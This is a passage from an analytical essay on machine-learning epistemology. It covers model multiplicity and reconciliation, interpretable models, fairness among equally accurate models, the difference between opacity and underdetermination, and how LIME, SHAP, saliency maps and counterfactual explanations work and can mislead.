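Another option is to abstain when the models disagree. Take the two models from earlier that are each correct for 950 of 1,000 patients and disagree about 60. They agree about the other 940 and are correct for 920 of those, an accuracy of 97.9%. Doctors would judge the 60 disputed patients themselves. This is sensible when only 6% of patients are disputed, but much less useful when conflicting predictions are as common as they were in the COMPAS records. Abstaining also doesn't correct the predictions for the 20 patients whom both models get wrong.

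In 2023 Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein proposed reconciling the models instead. Suppose model A gives a group of 200 patients an average risk of 70%, and model B gives the same group 40%. Whatever share of these patients return, at least one model must be off by 15 points or more. If 45% return, A is 25 points too high, so the hospital subtracts 25 points from A's forecasts for this group. This makes A more accurate and brings it closer to B. Each correction to a reasonably large group lowers the squared error by at least a fixed amount. Since the error can't fall below zero, the corrections must end, and by then no large disagreement remains.

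Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, turned this idea into a practical procedure. For each of four prediction tasks, they trained a variety of models, including logistic regressions, random forests and neural networks, and kept the 25 with the lowest squared error on a validation set (examples they had kept out of training). The procedure then runs as follows:

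1. Find the pairs of models whose forecasts differ most on the validation set.
2. For each pair, collect the cases where one model's forecast exceeds the other's by more than a set amount. If each model is sometimes the higher one, use the direction with more cases.
3. Compare both models with the recorded outcomes of those cases, and pick out the model with the larger squared error.
4. Shift all of that model's forecasts for those cases by the same amount, partly towards the recorded outcomes and partly towards the original average of all 25 models.
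5. Keep the shift only if it reduces the model's error on those cases by a set minimum. If it does, make the same shift for new cases where the same two models disagree in the same direction.
6. Repeat until the models nearly agree or no further shift passes the test.

The researchers repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The table compares the results with simple averaging. Disagreement is the share of cases where two models' forecasts differ by more than five percentage points.

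| Task | Change in disagreement | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | −99.7% | +0.3% |
| Reoffending within two years (COMPAS) | −99.8% | −0.7% |
| Residential mobility | −90.5% | +1.0% |
| Travel time | −96.1% | +2.6% |

The procedure almost eliminated disagreement with little or no loss of accuracy, though the best single model was slightly more accurate on three of the four tasks. The main benefit is that the forecast about a person no longer depends much on which model the developers happened to pick.

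Agreement between models can also be less useful than it seems. Suppose that A predicts that all 60 disputed patients will return, B predicts that none will, and 30 do. If nothing else distinguishes these patients, reconciliation should move both models towards 50%. That is the right forecast given the evidence, but it doesn't help the doctor tell which patients will return. The procedure can't produce even that forecast for the 45-year-old who takes six medicines, because the hospital has no records of similar patients to use in correcting either model.

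Errors that all the models share are a more serious problem, because the procedure checks for errors only where models disagree. If every network in the set treats surgeons' ink marks as a sign of skin cancer, no pair will disagree about a marked mole. Haghighat and colleagues recognise this and add a step called local patching, which compares each model's forecasts with the outcomes of similar cases. They report that the combined method reduced the average gap between forecasts and the outcomes of similar cases by 6% to 14%. However, a majority vote among the models, which corrects none of them, reduced it by more on every task. Their measure gives better scores to forecasts close to 0 or 1 even when such confidence is unwarranted, so the 6% to 14% reduction is weak evidence that patching corrected shared errors.

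They also tried changing labels that the models' average prediction strongly contradicts, assuming these cases are outliers. This may correct some mistakes in the records. But if the models are all wrong in the same way, the labels that contradict them are the only evidence of the error, and the method would overwrite that evidence.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers behind that procedure, has long argued for using interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow directly, in high-stakes decisions. Many developers assume that such models must be less accurate. In 2019 Rudin gave a counterexample, a list of three short rules that predicts rearrest from age, sex and earlier offences about as accurately as the secret commercial system COMPAS.

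Semenova, Rudin and Parr argued in 2022 that such cases should be common, because a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that one in 1,000 models in a complicated class is nearly as good as the best, and that the class contains 5,000 simple models. If the simple models were like random draws from the class, the chance that at least one was nearly as good as the best would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

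Simple models aren't random draws. The assumption is fairly plausible for rearrest, where a few facts about a person carry most of the information and the rest is close to noise. It is implausible for recognising faces from pixels, since no short list of rules about individual pixels comes close to working. Where the argument does apply, opacity is a choice, and a bank that uses a huge network when a five-line rule would do equally well can't justify the network by saying that accurate models are hard to understand. Rudin and other co-authors extended the argument in 2024, saying that people with many good models to choose from can pick one that fits their knowledge and needs.

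Five-line rules are not expected to write essays, so language models need a different approach to interpretability. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model with some built-in interpretability. The team compiled a list of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, then trained a separate system to label passages with them. That system labelled over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and Steerling-8B learned to predict the labels as well as the text. Just before it produces an output, the model must express its internal state as a sum of contributions from labelled concepts and an unlabelled remainder. Since the last step only adds these up, anyone with the model can calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered the score of a possible next word. Developers can also strengthen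 or weaken a concept to change what the model writes.

This design lowered performance only slightly, and the drop didn't grow when the team trained models across a thousandfold range of computing power. Larger models also relied more on the labelled concepts and less on the remainder. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for comparable open models that had used two to sixteen times as much computing power.

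These results are evidence against the idea that interpretability must get harder as models grow. But Steerling-8B isn't interpretable in the way a rule list is. A reader can see that a medical concept made a certain word more likely, but can't follow how the billions of weights before that step determined that the concept applied. Part of each prediction may also come from the remainder, which has no labels.

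Even when models are fully interpretable, many can perform about equally well. Parikh's example of more than 1,000 small decision trees within 1% of the best one concerns the same sort of task as Rudin's three rules. Someone could read all the trees and still not know which to believe. Reading them does show where they differ, which helps someone with relevant outside knowledge, as it would help the doctor with her two readmission rules.

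### Choosing a fairer model

Black, Raghavan and Barocas argued in 2022 that multiplicity is an opportunity as well as a problem. If many models are equally accurate, developers can choose the fairest one without losing accuracy.

Suppose that a bank tests two models on 500 women and 500 men, and that the same number of women and men would repay a loan. Model A wrongly rejects 60 of the women and 20 of the men. Model B wrongly rejects 40 of each. Both wrongly accept 20 people, so each makes 100 mistakes and is 90% accurate. By choosing B, the bank spreads wrongful rejections evenly between women and men without losing accuracy. If its developers had stopped at the first model that reached 90%, they might never have found B.

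This is a strong argument for searching the Rashomon set, but "fairer" needs a definition. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), describes how critics accused COMPAS of having different false positive and false negative rates for different groups. Others later showed that people with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate regardless of group. Researchers then proved that, outside trivial cases, no model can satisfy both standards. Developers must also check the chosen model on fresh data, because a model picked as the fairest of 100 on one test set is probably less fair than that test suggests.

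A lender that can choose a fairer model from many equally good ones can also choose a less fair one. In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, Cavus (2026) used nine sets of credit records to study calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies. Calibration reduced disagreement between models whose probabilities had been badly off. When the probabilities were already good, it sometimes made them less accurate and increased disagreement. Cavus warns that a lender could try several respectable calibration methods, keep the one that rejects a particular applicant, and still pass an audit of overall performance.

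Black and colleagues also see a difficulty for individuals, which they call a "crisis of justifiability". Model B rejects at least 20 men who would have repaid and whom model A accepts. The bank can truthfully tell them that it chose B because it was fairer. This may justify its choice of model, but it gives the bank no better reason to believe that any of these men would have defaulted.

### Do ties require social values?

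Fairness is a social value, and some philosophers think such values are unavoidable in machine learning because the data never determine the model. Norton criticises an argument of this form about science, which he calls the "gap argument". According to this argument, evidence leaves a gap between data and theory that social or political factors must fill. Norton denies that there is always such a gap, and adds that even where there is one, further evidence is needed to show what filled it.

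Gabbrielle Johnson made this argument about machine learning in 2024, and Sterkenburg sets it out in detail. She says that developers who choose a method's inductive assumptions by purely intellectual standards, such as accuracy and simplicity, would still have to justify their choice of standards, and that the justification will probably depend on what the program is for and where people will use it. A standard such as simplicity can also have social assumptions built into it, which keep it from being neutral. In her example, trials of a sleeping drug took the simpler approach of treating the male body as typical and ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism. Regulators approved the drug, and women took doses that were too high.

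Sterkenburg thinks this conclusion is hasty. Developers often choose an assumption because they believe it is true of their subject. When LeCun and colleagues built a network to read handwritten digits in 1989, they designed it to detect the same local features in every part of the image. They believed that a feature that helps to identify a digit in one corner is likely to help in another, which is a belief about images and not a social value. If, as a sceptic might say, nobody can ultimately justify such beliefs, Sterkenburg answers that social values can't justify them either, since otherwise they would have solved the problem of induction.

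Sterkenburg agrees with Johnson that other considerations always enter in practice. LeCun's team measured error by squared differences partly because gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly, and a simple count of mistakes doesn't. This convenience is not evidence that the resulting model is right, and Sterkenburg leaves open whether it belongs with social values. Many choices between equally good models are made for no reason. For example, developers who use the network produced by the first random seed they tried have not relied on evidence or values.

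Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, gives a more direct argument, based on the costs of different mistakes. A bank can lose money by lending to someone who defaults, or lose business by rejecting someone who would have repaid. If a default costs four times as much as a lost customer, the bank minimises its expected costs by rejecting anyone whose risk of default is above 20%. If the two mistakes cost the same, the cut-off is 50%. A bank with the 20% cut-off would reject an applicant with a 30% risk, while a bank with the 50% cut-off would accept them. Developers often build such costs into training, so two banks with identical records can end up with different models. Karaca concludes that social values shape both the building of a model and the decision about whether it is good enough to use, but not the measurement of how well its predictions match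 the test data.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should avoid such judgements by reporting only probabilities. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child and a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey may face the same chance that a batch of polio vaccine is contaminated, but the consequences of a mistake differ. Each can take the scientist's probability and weigh the consequences for their own case. Similarly, the two banks can agree that the applicant's risk is 30% and still treat her differently.

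Jeffrey's division of labour assumes there is one probability to report. Suppose two equally accurate models estimate an applicant's risk of default at 15% and 60%. A bank that particularly fears defaults might reasonably act on the higher figure, much as a doctor might order a scan because one of two models predicts cancer. But the cost of a default is not evidence about whether this applicant will default, so the bank has no more reason to believe 60% than 15%.

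## Whether opacity and underdetermination are separate problems

If opacity and underdetermination are separate problems, each should be able to occur without the other. The readmission rules and the sealed calculator suggest that each can. Two more detailed examples show how much harm each problem does on its own and what would fix it.

### Two rules that anyone can read

A bank has records of 10,000 old loans and is considering two rules for new ones. The job rule is to lend to anyone who has been in the same job for at least two years. The savings rule is to lend to anyone who has a savings account with the bank. At the time of the old loans, the bank lent to everyone who asked, but it opened savings accounts for all customers who had been in the same job for at least two years and for no one else. The two rules therefore always agree in the records, and each is right for 95% of the loans.

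The bank then starts offering savings accounts to everyone, and the rules now disagree about 10% of new applicants. Suppose job length is what really predicts repayment, and that it still does so 95% of the time. Among 1,000 new applicants, both rules correctly predict 855 of the 900 cases on which they agree. Of the other 100, the job rule gets 95 right and the savings rule gets 5. So the job rule is still 95% accurate overall, while the savings rule has fallen to 86%. If savings were what mattered, these two accuracies would be reversed.

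The loan officer can read both rules in a few seconds, but she can't tell from reading them which one will fail. No number of additional records of the old kind would help either, because when the two features agree, repayment is equally likely whichever of them matters.

A single loan to a disputed applicant provides more evidence than all of those. Suppose a woman who has held her job for a long time but has no savings account repays her loan. This was 95% likely if the job rule is right and 5% likely if the savings rule is right, so her repayment multiplies the odds in favour of the job rule by 19. If the officer began with even odds, they are now 19 to 1. A second case like hers would make them 361 to 1, while a second case that pointed equally strongly the other way would instead return them to even.

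These odds compare only two rules, and at least two more fit the old records: lending to anyone with either feature, and lending only to people with both. The woman's repayment supports the "either" rule as much as the job rule. To tell those two apart, the bank also needs outcomes for people who have savings but a new job.

Underdetermination also affects readable models in real research. Anyone could read D'Amour and colleagues' 1,000 linear models of eye pressure, yet the models performed differently from one another on new populations. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* doesn't class the astronomers' present imaging programs as opaque, although the telescope data fit many different images.

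### A network with every answer checked

A factory uses a neural network to decide whether to stop a production line. The network takes readings from 16 sensors, each either on or off. The engineers have all two million of the network's weights but don't know what any of its units represents. They also have a safety standard that specifies the right decision for every combination of readings.

There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations. The engineers quickly run the network on all of them, and every output matches the standard. They are now justified in believing that the next output will be correct, although the network is as opaque to them as before. The possibility of rival models doesn't undermine this belief, because any model that passed the same check would give the same output for every combination. Distribution shift can change how often each combination occurs, but it can't introduce an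 unchecked one.

The check settles what the network does and leaves open how it does it. One network might in effect count the sensors that are on, while another might store something like a long list of exceptions. If both gave the same 65,536 outputs, no test of this kind could tell them apart. The engineer would need to know the mechanism if she wanted to extend the network to a seventeenth sensor and predict the result, but she doesn't need it to trust the outputs she has checked. (She does need to assume that the sensors work and that the standard is right. If the factory installs a new machine with different safety needs, the old check will be of little use.)

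Hardly any useful network has few enough possible inputs for developers to test them all. Even a 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white image has about 10²³⁶ possible versions. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, suggests that developers might still cover all the possible inputs for narrow tasks, such as reading printed characters in a few fonts, but admits that it would be hard to confirm that they had covered every position, background and speck of noise.

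The two examples fill two of the four possible combinations:

| | The evidence settles the answers | The evidence leaves rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **People can follow the model** | The pharmacy's nine-number network, which has only four possible inputs | The bank's lending rules |
| **Nobody can follow the model** | The factory's 16-input network | The 50 copies of a photograph classifier that D'Amour and colleagues trained |

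Most disputes about machine learning concern models like the photograph classifiers, which have both problems. This may be why people often treat them as a single problem.

### How each problem undermines belief

Underdetermination gives the loan officer a specific reason to doubt some of her model's recommendations. If she uses the savings rule, it will recommend lending to a man with savings and a new job, but the job rule would recommend against it. She has no such reason for doubt about the nine-tenths of applicants on whom the rules agree.

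By contrast, learning that nobody understands the factory's network gives an engineer no new reason to doubt any of its 65,536 outputs. Opacity is harmful when the checks are incomplete, because it can then hide a shortcut. How much opacity matters for belief therefore depends on how much remains unchecked.

Opacity and underdetermination also have different remedies. Opacity is relative to a person, so an engineer who studies the network for long enough may overcome it without learning anything new about the factory. Underdetermination depends on the available evidence and affects everyone who has only that evidence, including the people who wrote the rules. The bank can overcome it by collecting outcomes for disputed applicants, though these outcomes won't add to its knowledge of how either rule works.

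### Opacity as underdetermination about the model

Someone could accept both examples and still hold that there is only one problem, underdetermination, which sometimes concerns the world and sometimes the model. On this view, the bank's evidence fits several hypotheses about borrowers, while the factory's check fits several hypotheses about what happens inside the network. Calling the network opaque would just mean that its behaviour doesn't determine its mechanism.

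That is a fair description of secret models. An applicant who sees only a bank's decisions can think of many formulas that would have produced them. If the bank publishes its formula and the formula is short, the model is no longer opaque to her.

Underdetermination is a poor description of the opacity of a model whose weights are public. A radiologist who spent 19 months working through a network's multiplications knew its calculation exactly, so she had no rival hypotheses about it left to rule out. But she still faced what Stein and Raidl call prediction opacity, because she couldn't tell whether a shadow or an annotation had raised the score. The weights determine how the score would change without the annotation, but she couldn't work out the answer from them.

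In mathematics, people often have enough information to determine an answer without knowing the answer. Someone given the number 8,633 has everything she needs to find its prime factors, but she may not know that they are 89 and 97. It would be odd to say that her evidence supports several factorisations equally well.

A person who could instantly work out every consequence of what she knows would not face the problem of opacity, but she would still face underdetermination. Given the network's weights, she would know how its output depends on every pixel of every possible image. But given the bank's 10,000 records, she would be exactly as unsure as the loan officer about which rule to use.

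A defender of the single-problem view could reply that even complete knowledge of a network's weights may leave several equally good descriptions of it in human terms. That may be true, but the radiologist has a different problem, because she doesn't have even one good description.

### Opacity as missing evidence about the world

Another way to merge the problems is to treat apparent opacity as a lack of evidence about the world. The philosopher Paul Grünke does this by definition. In a talk on particle physics, Grünke distinguished opacity that comes from complexity, opacity that comes from the method of machine learning, and "model-opacity", which arises because the connection between a model and the physical phenomenon is underdetermined. In *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, Grünke (2022) argues that model-opacity could be a fundamental problem for machine learning,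 whereas the opacity of computer simulations doesn't in principle stop scientists from learning from them.

The problem he describes is real, but "opacity" is a confusing name for it. By this definition the bank's two rules would be opaque, because the records don't show which feature is connected with repayment. Grünke also applies his terms to chess, comparing the traditional program Stockfish with AlphaZero, which uses a neural network. Chess seems to be a case of opacity without underdetermination. The rules of the game are completely known and determine whether a move is good, so nobody is missing evidence about the world. It can still be very hard to understand why a network rates a move highly.

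Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues more fully for looking outside the model. When scientists can't use an opaque network to understand a phenomenon, such as a disease, she attributes this to *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Her first example is a transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling used two types of coin on a checkerboard to represent two groups of people in a neighbourhood. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other type, it moves to the nearest empty square. The coins end up segregated, even though each would have stayed where only 30% of its neighbours were like itself. The model shows how individual preferences could produce segregation without racist institutions. But when Schelling introduced it, nobody had evidence that such preferences caused segregation in real cities. Clark's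 work from 1991 and 1992 later provided limited evidence. The model could then help to explain real segregation, although nobody had learned anything new about how the coins move.

Sullivan adds that scientists often don't need to know how a program carries out a calculation. One program may compute 7! (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) by keeping a running product, while another may first break the problem down into its smallest parts and then do all the multiplications. Both give 5,040, and a climate scientist whose model needs factorials can ignore the difference.

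She then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- Esteva and colleagues' network (2017) identifies melanoma from photographs. Doctors already had extensive evidence that the appearance of a mole is a sign of cancer. (The network is unreliable on darker skin, because its training pictures showed mostly white skin.)
- Deep Patient, which Miotto and colleagues built in 2016, predicts 78 medical conditions from patients' records. It did badly on diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the tests didn't single out the patients at risk. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
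- Wang and Kosinski's network (2018) guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it could tell a gay person from a straight one with a score of 91% for men and 83% for women. The researchers took this as support for a theory that hormones in the womb affect both orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also picked up on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

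Sullivan thinks the melanoma network gives scientists the most understanding and the orientation network the least. Since the networks are equally opaque, the difference must come from link uncertainty.

The philosophers Räz and Beisbart reply that this comparison shows that link uncertainty matters, which they accept, but can't show that opacity doesn't matter. If three plants get equally little water but different amounts of light, the one with the most light may grow tallest, but more water might have helped all three.

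They also reject the comparison with factorials. People know what a factorial is before they choose a program to compute it. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the only description anyone has of the function it computes is the network itself. Knowing that the network usually gives the right digit is not enough to identify that function.

Their main argument is that scientists can't use a network to explain a phenomenon unless they know why the network succeeds, since it might be succeeding for the wrong reasons. Scientists often don't know why a network succeeds. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that deep networks can fit training pictures even when the labels are shuffled, yet the same kinds of network do well on new pictures when trained with correct labels. The standard measures of how rich a class of functions is could not explain the difference. Later work has made progress,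 but mostly on simplified networks.

Räz and Beisbart hope that theorems bounding a network's error will eventually help, because a network that must do well even in the worst case probably doesn't rely on misleading features. This seems too optimistic if the theorems assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data. A skin-cancer network that relied on surgeons' ink marks could stay within such a bound and still fail at a hospital where surgeons don't draw them.

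Still, the ink marks support Räz and Beisbart's broader claim that link uncertainty and ignorance of the model affect each other. Doctors' knowledge that a mole's appearance indicates cancer is a reason to trust the melanoma network only if the network responds to the mole. Someone who doesn't know whether it responds to the mole or the ink can't tell whether the medical evidence applies. Räz and Beisbart conclude that the two problems can't be neatly separated. That is true in practice, but the problems are still distinct, since Schelling knew exactly how his coins moved but lacked evidence about real cities.

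In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan later distinguished an external problem of opacity from an internal one. The external problem is to connect a model's data and the patterns it finds with the world. The internal problem is to confirm that the patterns people extract from a model are the ones it uses. Scientists deliberately put the patterns into a traditional model, but they have to extract them from a trained network afterwards. She argues that both problems demand more work when mistakes would do more harm. For example, people have long used theories about faces and character to justify racism and eugenics, so she would require more evidence before accepting the orientation network's patterns as true of people.

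The external problem can begin with the data. In a study of racial bias in American police stops, Pierson and colleagues (2020) had to use the driver's race as recorded by the officer. They suggested that a third person could instead judge it from the driver's licence photograph. Inspecting the inside of a model would not show which record was more accurate.

### How far link uncertainty is underdetermination

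In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) argues that Sullivan was wrong to compare trained networks with simplified models like Schelling's. Networks are grounded in data from the start, so Jensen classes them as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without explaining what causes them. Sailors' tide tables were models of this kind long before anyone could explain the tides. In Jensen's view, the obstacle to understanding is "mechanism uncertainty", which means not knowing the real-world causes of the relationships a network has found, rather than not knowing how the network works.

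This describes Deep Patient well. Its developers had good evidence that medical records predict schizophrenia, but they couldn't explain why. But data support a model only for the kinds of cases they cover. Both of the bank's rules are supported by 10,000 loans, yet for a man with savings and a new job, it is still uncertain whether either rule is linked to repayment. So Jensen's criticism reduces the role of link uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it.

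Mechanism uncertainty can be a form of underdetermination. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, gives the example of the theory that bad air causes disease. In the nineteenth century, foul smells, sewage and stagnant water predicted outbreaks, which fitted both the bad-air theory and the germ theory. More cases of the same kind might not have settled which theory was right. Scientists needed evidence that separated the effects of smells from those of microbes.

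McCormick says that evidence *identifies* the answer to a question if every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions gives the same answer. Suppose a health officer's evidence fits both the theory that the smell of sewage causes disease and the theory that germs in sewage do. Both theories imply that a street beside an open sewer will have more disease than other streets, so he can trust that forecast without knowing which theory is true. But they disagree about whether perfuming the street would help, so his evidence doesn't identify an answer to that question. The same evidence can therefore justify trust in a prediction without showing what to do about it.

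In cases like this, link uncertainty and underdetermination largely coincide, because the evidence that would connect a model with the true cause would also rule out its rivals. In other cases, one problem can occur without the other. The link between the orientation network and hormones is very uncertain, but according to Sullivan the existing evidence counts against such a link, so the competing theories aren't equally good. And even if the link between moles and cancer is well established, 50 copies of a melanoma network could still classify a borderline mole differently. The medical evidence supports all the copies, so it doesn't help a doctor choose between them.

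Sullivan and Jensen are also concerned with understanding, which requires more than justified belief. A doctor may have good reason to believe that a patient will develop diabetes without understanding why. Link uncertainty is thus closer to underdetermination than to opacity, but it isn't quite the same as either.

### How opacity makes underdetermination harder to handle

Although the problems are separate, a bank with both is worse off than a bank with only one. Suppose each of the two lending rules is encoded in a large neural network. The networks give the same result for every old loan, and nobody can see that one relies on job length and the other on savings.

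The bank can still find out that the two networks differ by running both on new applicants and comparing the outputs, even without knowing who will repay. If the networks disagree about 10% of applicants, there is about a 96% chance that at least one disagreement will appear among the first 30. If they disagree about only one applicant in 1,000, the bank needs about 3,000 applicants for a similar chance. But the bank can only do this if it has trained a second network. If it has a single opaque network with an excellent test score, it may not realize that there is anything to compare.

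Opacity also makes a disagreement between models harder to resolve once it appears. A loan officer who can read the rules may know from experience whether job length or savings matters more. With the networks, she sees only that one recommends lending to an applicant and the other doesn't. She can't apply what she knows about borrowers until somebody works out what the networks are responding to, so the bank may have to wait to see whether loans are repaid.

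Scorzato argues that complexity causes a more basic difficulty by making reliability itself hard to estimate. He starts from underdetermination, meaning that data alone never single out one model. Every estimate of a model's error therefore depends on assumptions, including some about which rival models to take seriously.

Scorzato thinks that people in established sciences can usually agree on which theories are serious rivals, because each theory rests on a few assumptions that they can state and compare. For a deep network, nobody knows which details of its training affect its predictions, so a full list of its assumptions might have to include the initial weights and all the training data. It is therefore unclear which variations of the network count as serious rivals, and so what its margin of error means.

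Scorzato doesn't require anyone to follow every step of a calculation, since in most established theories a few equations determine all the steps. He compares deep learning with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which estimates quantities from a long series of random samples. Scientists often can't prove that this method will settle on a stable answer, but they have practical rules for predicting fairly accurately when it will. He says researchers have looked hard for similar rules for deep networks and haven't found them.

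This argument goes too far if it means that nobody can estimate a deep network's accuracy. A hospital that tests a network on a random sample of the patients it will treat can use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the network's accuracy without listing any rival models. Scorzato replies that future patients may not resemble past ones, which is true but applies to simple models too. His argument is much stronger for new kinds of patient, or for one particular patient, because the overall score is then of little use and the answer depends on which rivals one considers.

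Simple assumptions don't guarantee a single answer either. Logistic regression is a standard method that gives each feature a weight. In the bank's old records, job length and savings always agree, so the data fix only the sum of their two weights, and the method could put all of it on either feature. Scorzato's claim that logistic regression has one best set of weights once the features and data are fixed therefore fails for these records.

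Simple assumptions let people use outside knowledge. For example, if two epidemic forecasts assume different illness durations, doctors who know how long the illness lasts can choose between them. But nobody can look at the initial weights of a large network and tell which are medically implausible.

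## Whether explanation methods describe a model correctly

Researchers have developed post-hoc explanation methods to help people such as the loan officer find out what a neural network responds to. Each method takes a finished model and produces an account of its behaviour, such as a list of the features that mattered most for one applicant. The account has to be faithful, meaning it correctly describes what the model does. If it lists job length when the network uses savings, the officer is worse off than before, because she now has a bad reason for confidence.

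### Who needs which explanation

Zednik adapts a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr devised for studying the brain. The scheme distinguishes questions about what a system does, why and how it does it, and where in the hardware it happens. "What" questions concern which outputs go with which inputs, while "why" questions concern what in the world those outputs track.

In a probably apocryphal story, a network was trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones, but all the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud. A complete list of its outputs would have shown how it classified each photograph, but not that it was detecting the weather.

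In Zednik's bank example, the teller mainly asks "what", the engineer asks "how", and the loan officer, the applicant and a regulator looking for discrimination ask "why". An explanation that satisfies the engineer may therefore be useless to the applicant.

Explanations also differ in scope. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local interpretation, which concerns the parts of a single input that affect its prediction, from global interpretation, which concerns the features that matter in general. The best-known post-hoc methods are mostly local. They address "what" and "why" questions about one case but leave out the steps between the input and the prediction.

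### How the main methods work

The pharmacy's nine-number network is a convenient test for these methods because anyone can see what it does. It outputs 1 for a patient who takes exactly one of two drugs and 0 for everyone else. Suppose it has flagged a patient who takes drug A but not drug B.

**LIME**, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), approximates a complicated model near one case with a simple one. It makes altered copies of the case, runs the model on each copy, and then looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

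Σ *π*(*z*)·(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the original model, *z* is an altered copy of the original case, *π*(*z*) is a weight that shrinks as *z* gets further from that case, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. Usually *g* is linear, so the explanation is a short list of features with a weight for each.

There are only four possible versions of the pharmacy's patient. The network outputs 1 for her as she is, 0 if she stops drug A, 0 if she adds drug B, and 1 if she switches from A to B. Suppose that, when fitting a linear model, each version counts half as much for every fact that differs from the original. The best linear model then gives "takes A" and "doesn't take B" a weight of 1/3 each. If each version counts a tenth as much for every change, both weights rise to about 0.82, and if all versions count equally, both are zero. The explanation therefore depends heavily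 on how wide a neighbourhood the user chose. The linear model can also be badly wrong about other patients. With the halving rule, it gives 0.11 for someone who takes only drug B, while the network outputs 1.

**Shapley values** come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Lundberg and Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. The share of feature *i* is

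*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|!(*n* − |*S*| − 1)!/*n*!]·(*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*))

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, *n* is the number of features, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the features in *S* have this patient's values and the rest vary. In other words, the method adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each one makes.

Suppose half of the pharmacy's patients take drug A and, independently, half take drug B, so the network's average output is 0.5. Learning only that this patient takes A, or only that she doesn't take B, leaves the average at 0.5. Learning both raises it to 1. Whichever fact is learned second accounts for the whole increase of 0.5, so each fact gets a Shapley value of 0.25. These values correctly show how to divide the increase fairly between the two facts, but they don't show the pharmacist that the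 network would stop flagging the patient if she also took drug B.

With 50 features there are more than 10¹⁵ sets to consider, so programs usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of altered inputs or use the structure of a particular kind of model.

**Saliency maps** are used mainly for images. The simplest kind shows the slope ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ for each pixel *x*ᵢ, which is how fast the model's output *f* would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Computing the slopes for all 50,176 pixels of a chest X-ray takes about as long as running the network a few times.

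Slopes can mislead when the output has levelled off. For example, a score might rise from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stay at 1 for larger inputs. The slope at an input of 2 is then zero, even though the score would be zero without the input. The integrated gradients method addresses this by adding up the slopes along a path from a blank input to the real one. In this example, it correctly gives the input an importance of 1.

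Zednik describes another variant, layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward from the output, dividing responsibility for it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. Applied to a network that reads handwritten digits, it highlights pixels that together look like the digit. For the tank network, it would probably have highlighted the clouds. But Zednik notes that people can use a map to answer a "why" question only if they can recognise what it highlights, and networks often use patterns that nobody has a name for.

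**Counterfactual explanations** describe a change that would have led to a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed them in 2017 as something that a company could give to people affected by its decisions. To find one, a computer looks for an altered case *x*′ that minimises

*λ*·(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *y*′ is the desired output, *d* measures how far the altered case is from the real one, and *λ* sets how strongly the search insists on the desired output. The pharmacy's patient has two nearest counterfactuals: the network would not have flagged her if she took neither drug, or if she took both. Each is true, and the second is the one that matters if the drugs only work together.

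A counterfactual is easy to check, because anyone who can run the model can enter the altered case and look at the output. An applicant can learn from it what would have made a difference. But it describes only one point on the boundary between acceptance and rejection, so she can't infer much about the rest of the boundary.

### Scrambling the network

People can easily judge whether an explanation seems sensible, but a sensible explanation may not be faithful to the model. A saliency map that outlines the bird in a photograph looks right whether or not the network used the bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed testing whether a map changes when the network loses what it has learned, as it should if the map depends on that learning.

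"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether maps of the pixels that influence a classification depend on the network's learned weights. It replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting nearest the output, then recomputed the maps after each step and compared them with the originals. Maps of plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed as they should. So did maps from Grad-CAM, a method that shows which regions of an image contributed to a classification. But guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradients to produce cleaner pictures, gave almost the same map after the upper layers were randomized. It worked rather like an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without identifying them.

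Another test compared maps for a network trained on correct labels with maps for one trained on shuffled labels. Some methods still outlined the object for the second network, even though its training labels had no real relation to the images. Methods that multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness were prone to this, because the brightness values reproduce parts of the picture in the map.

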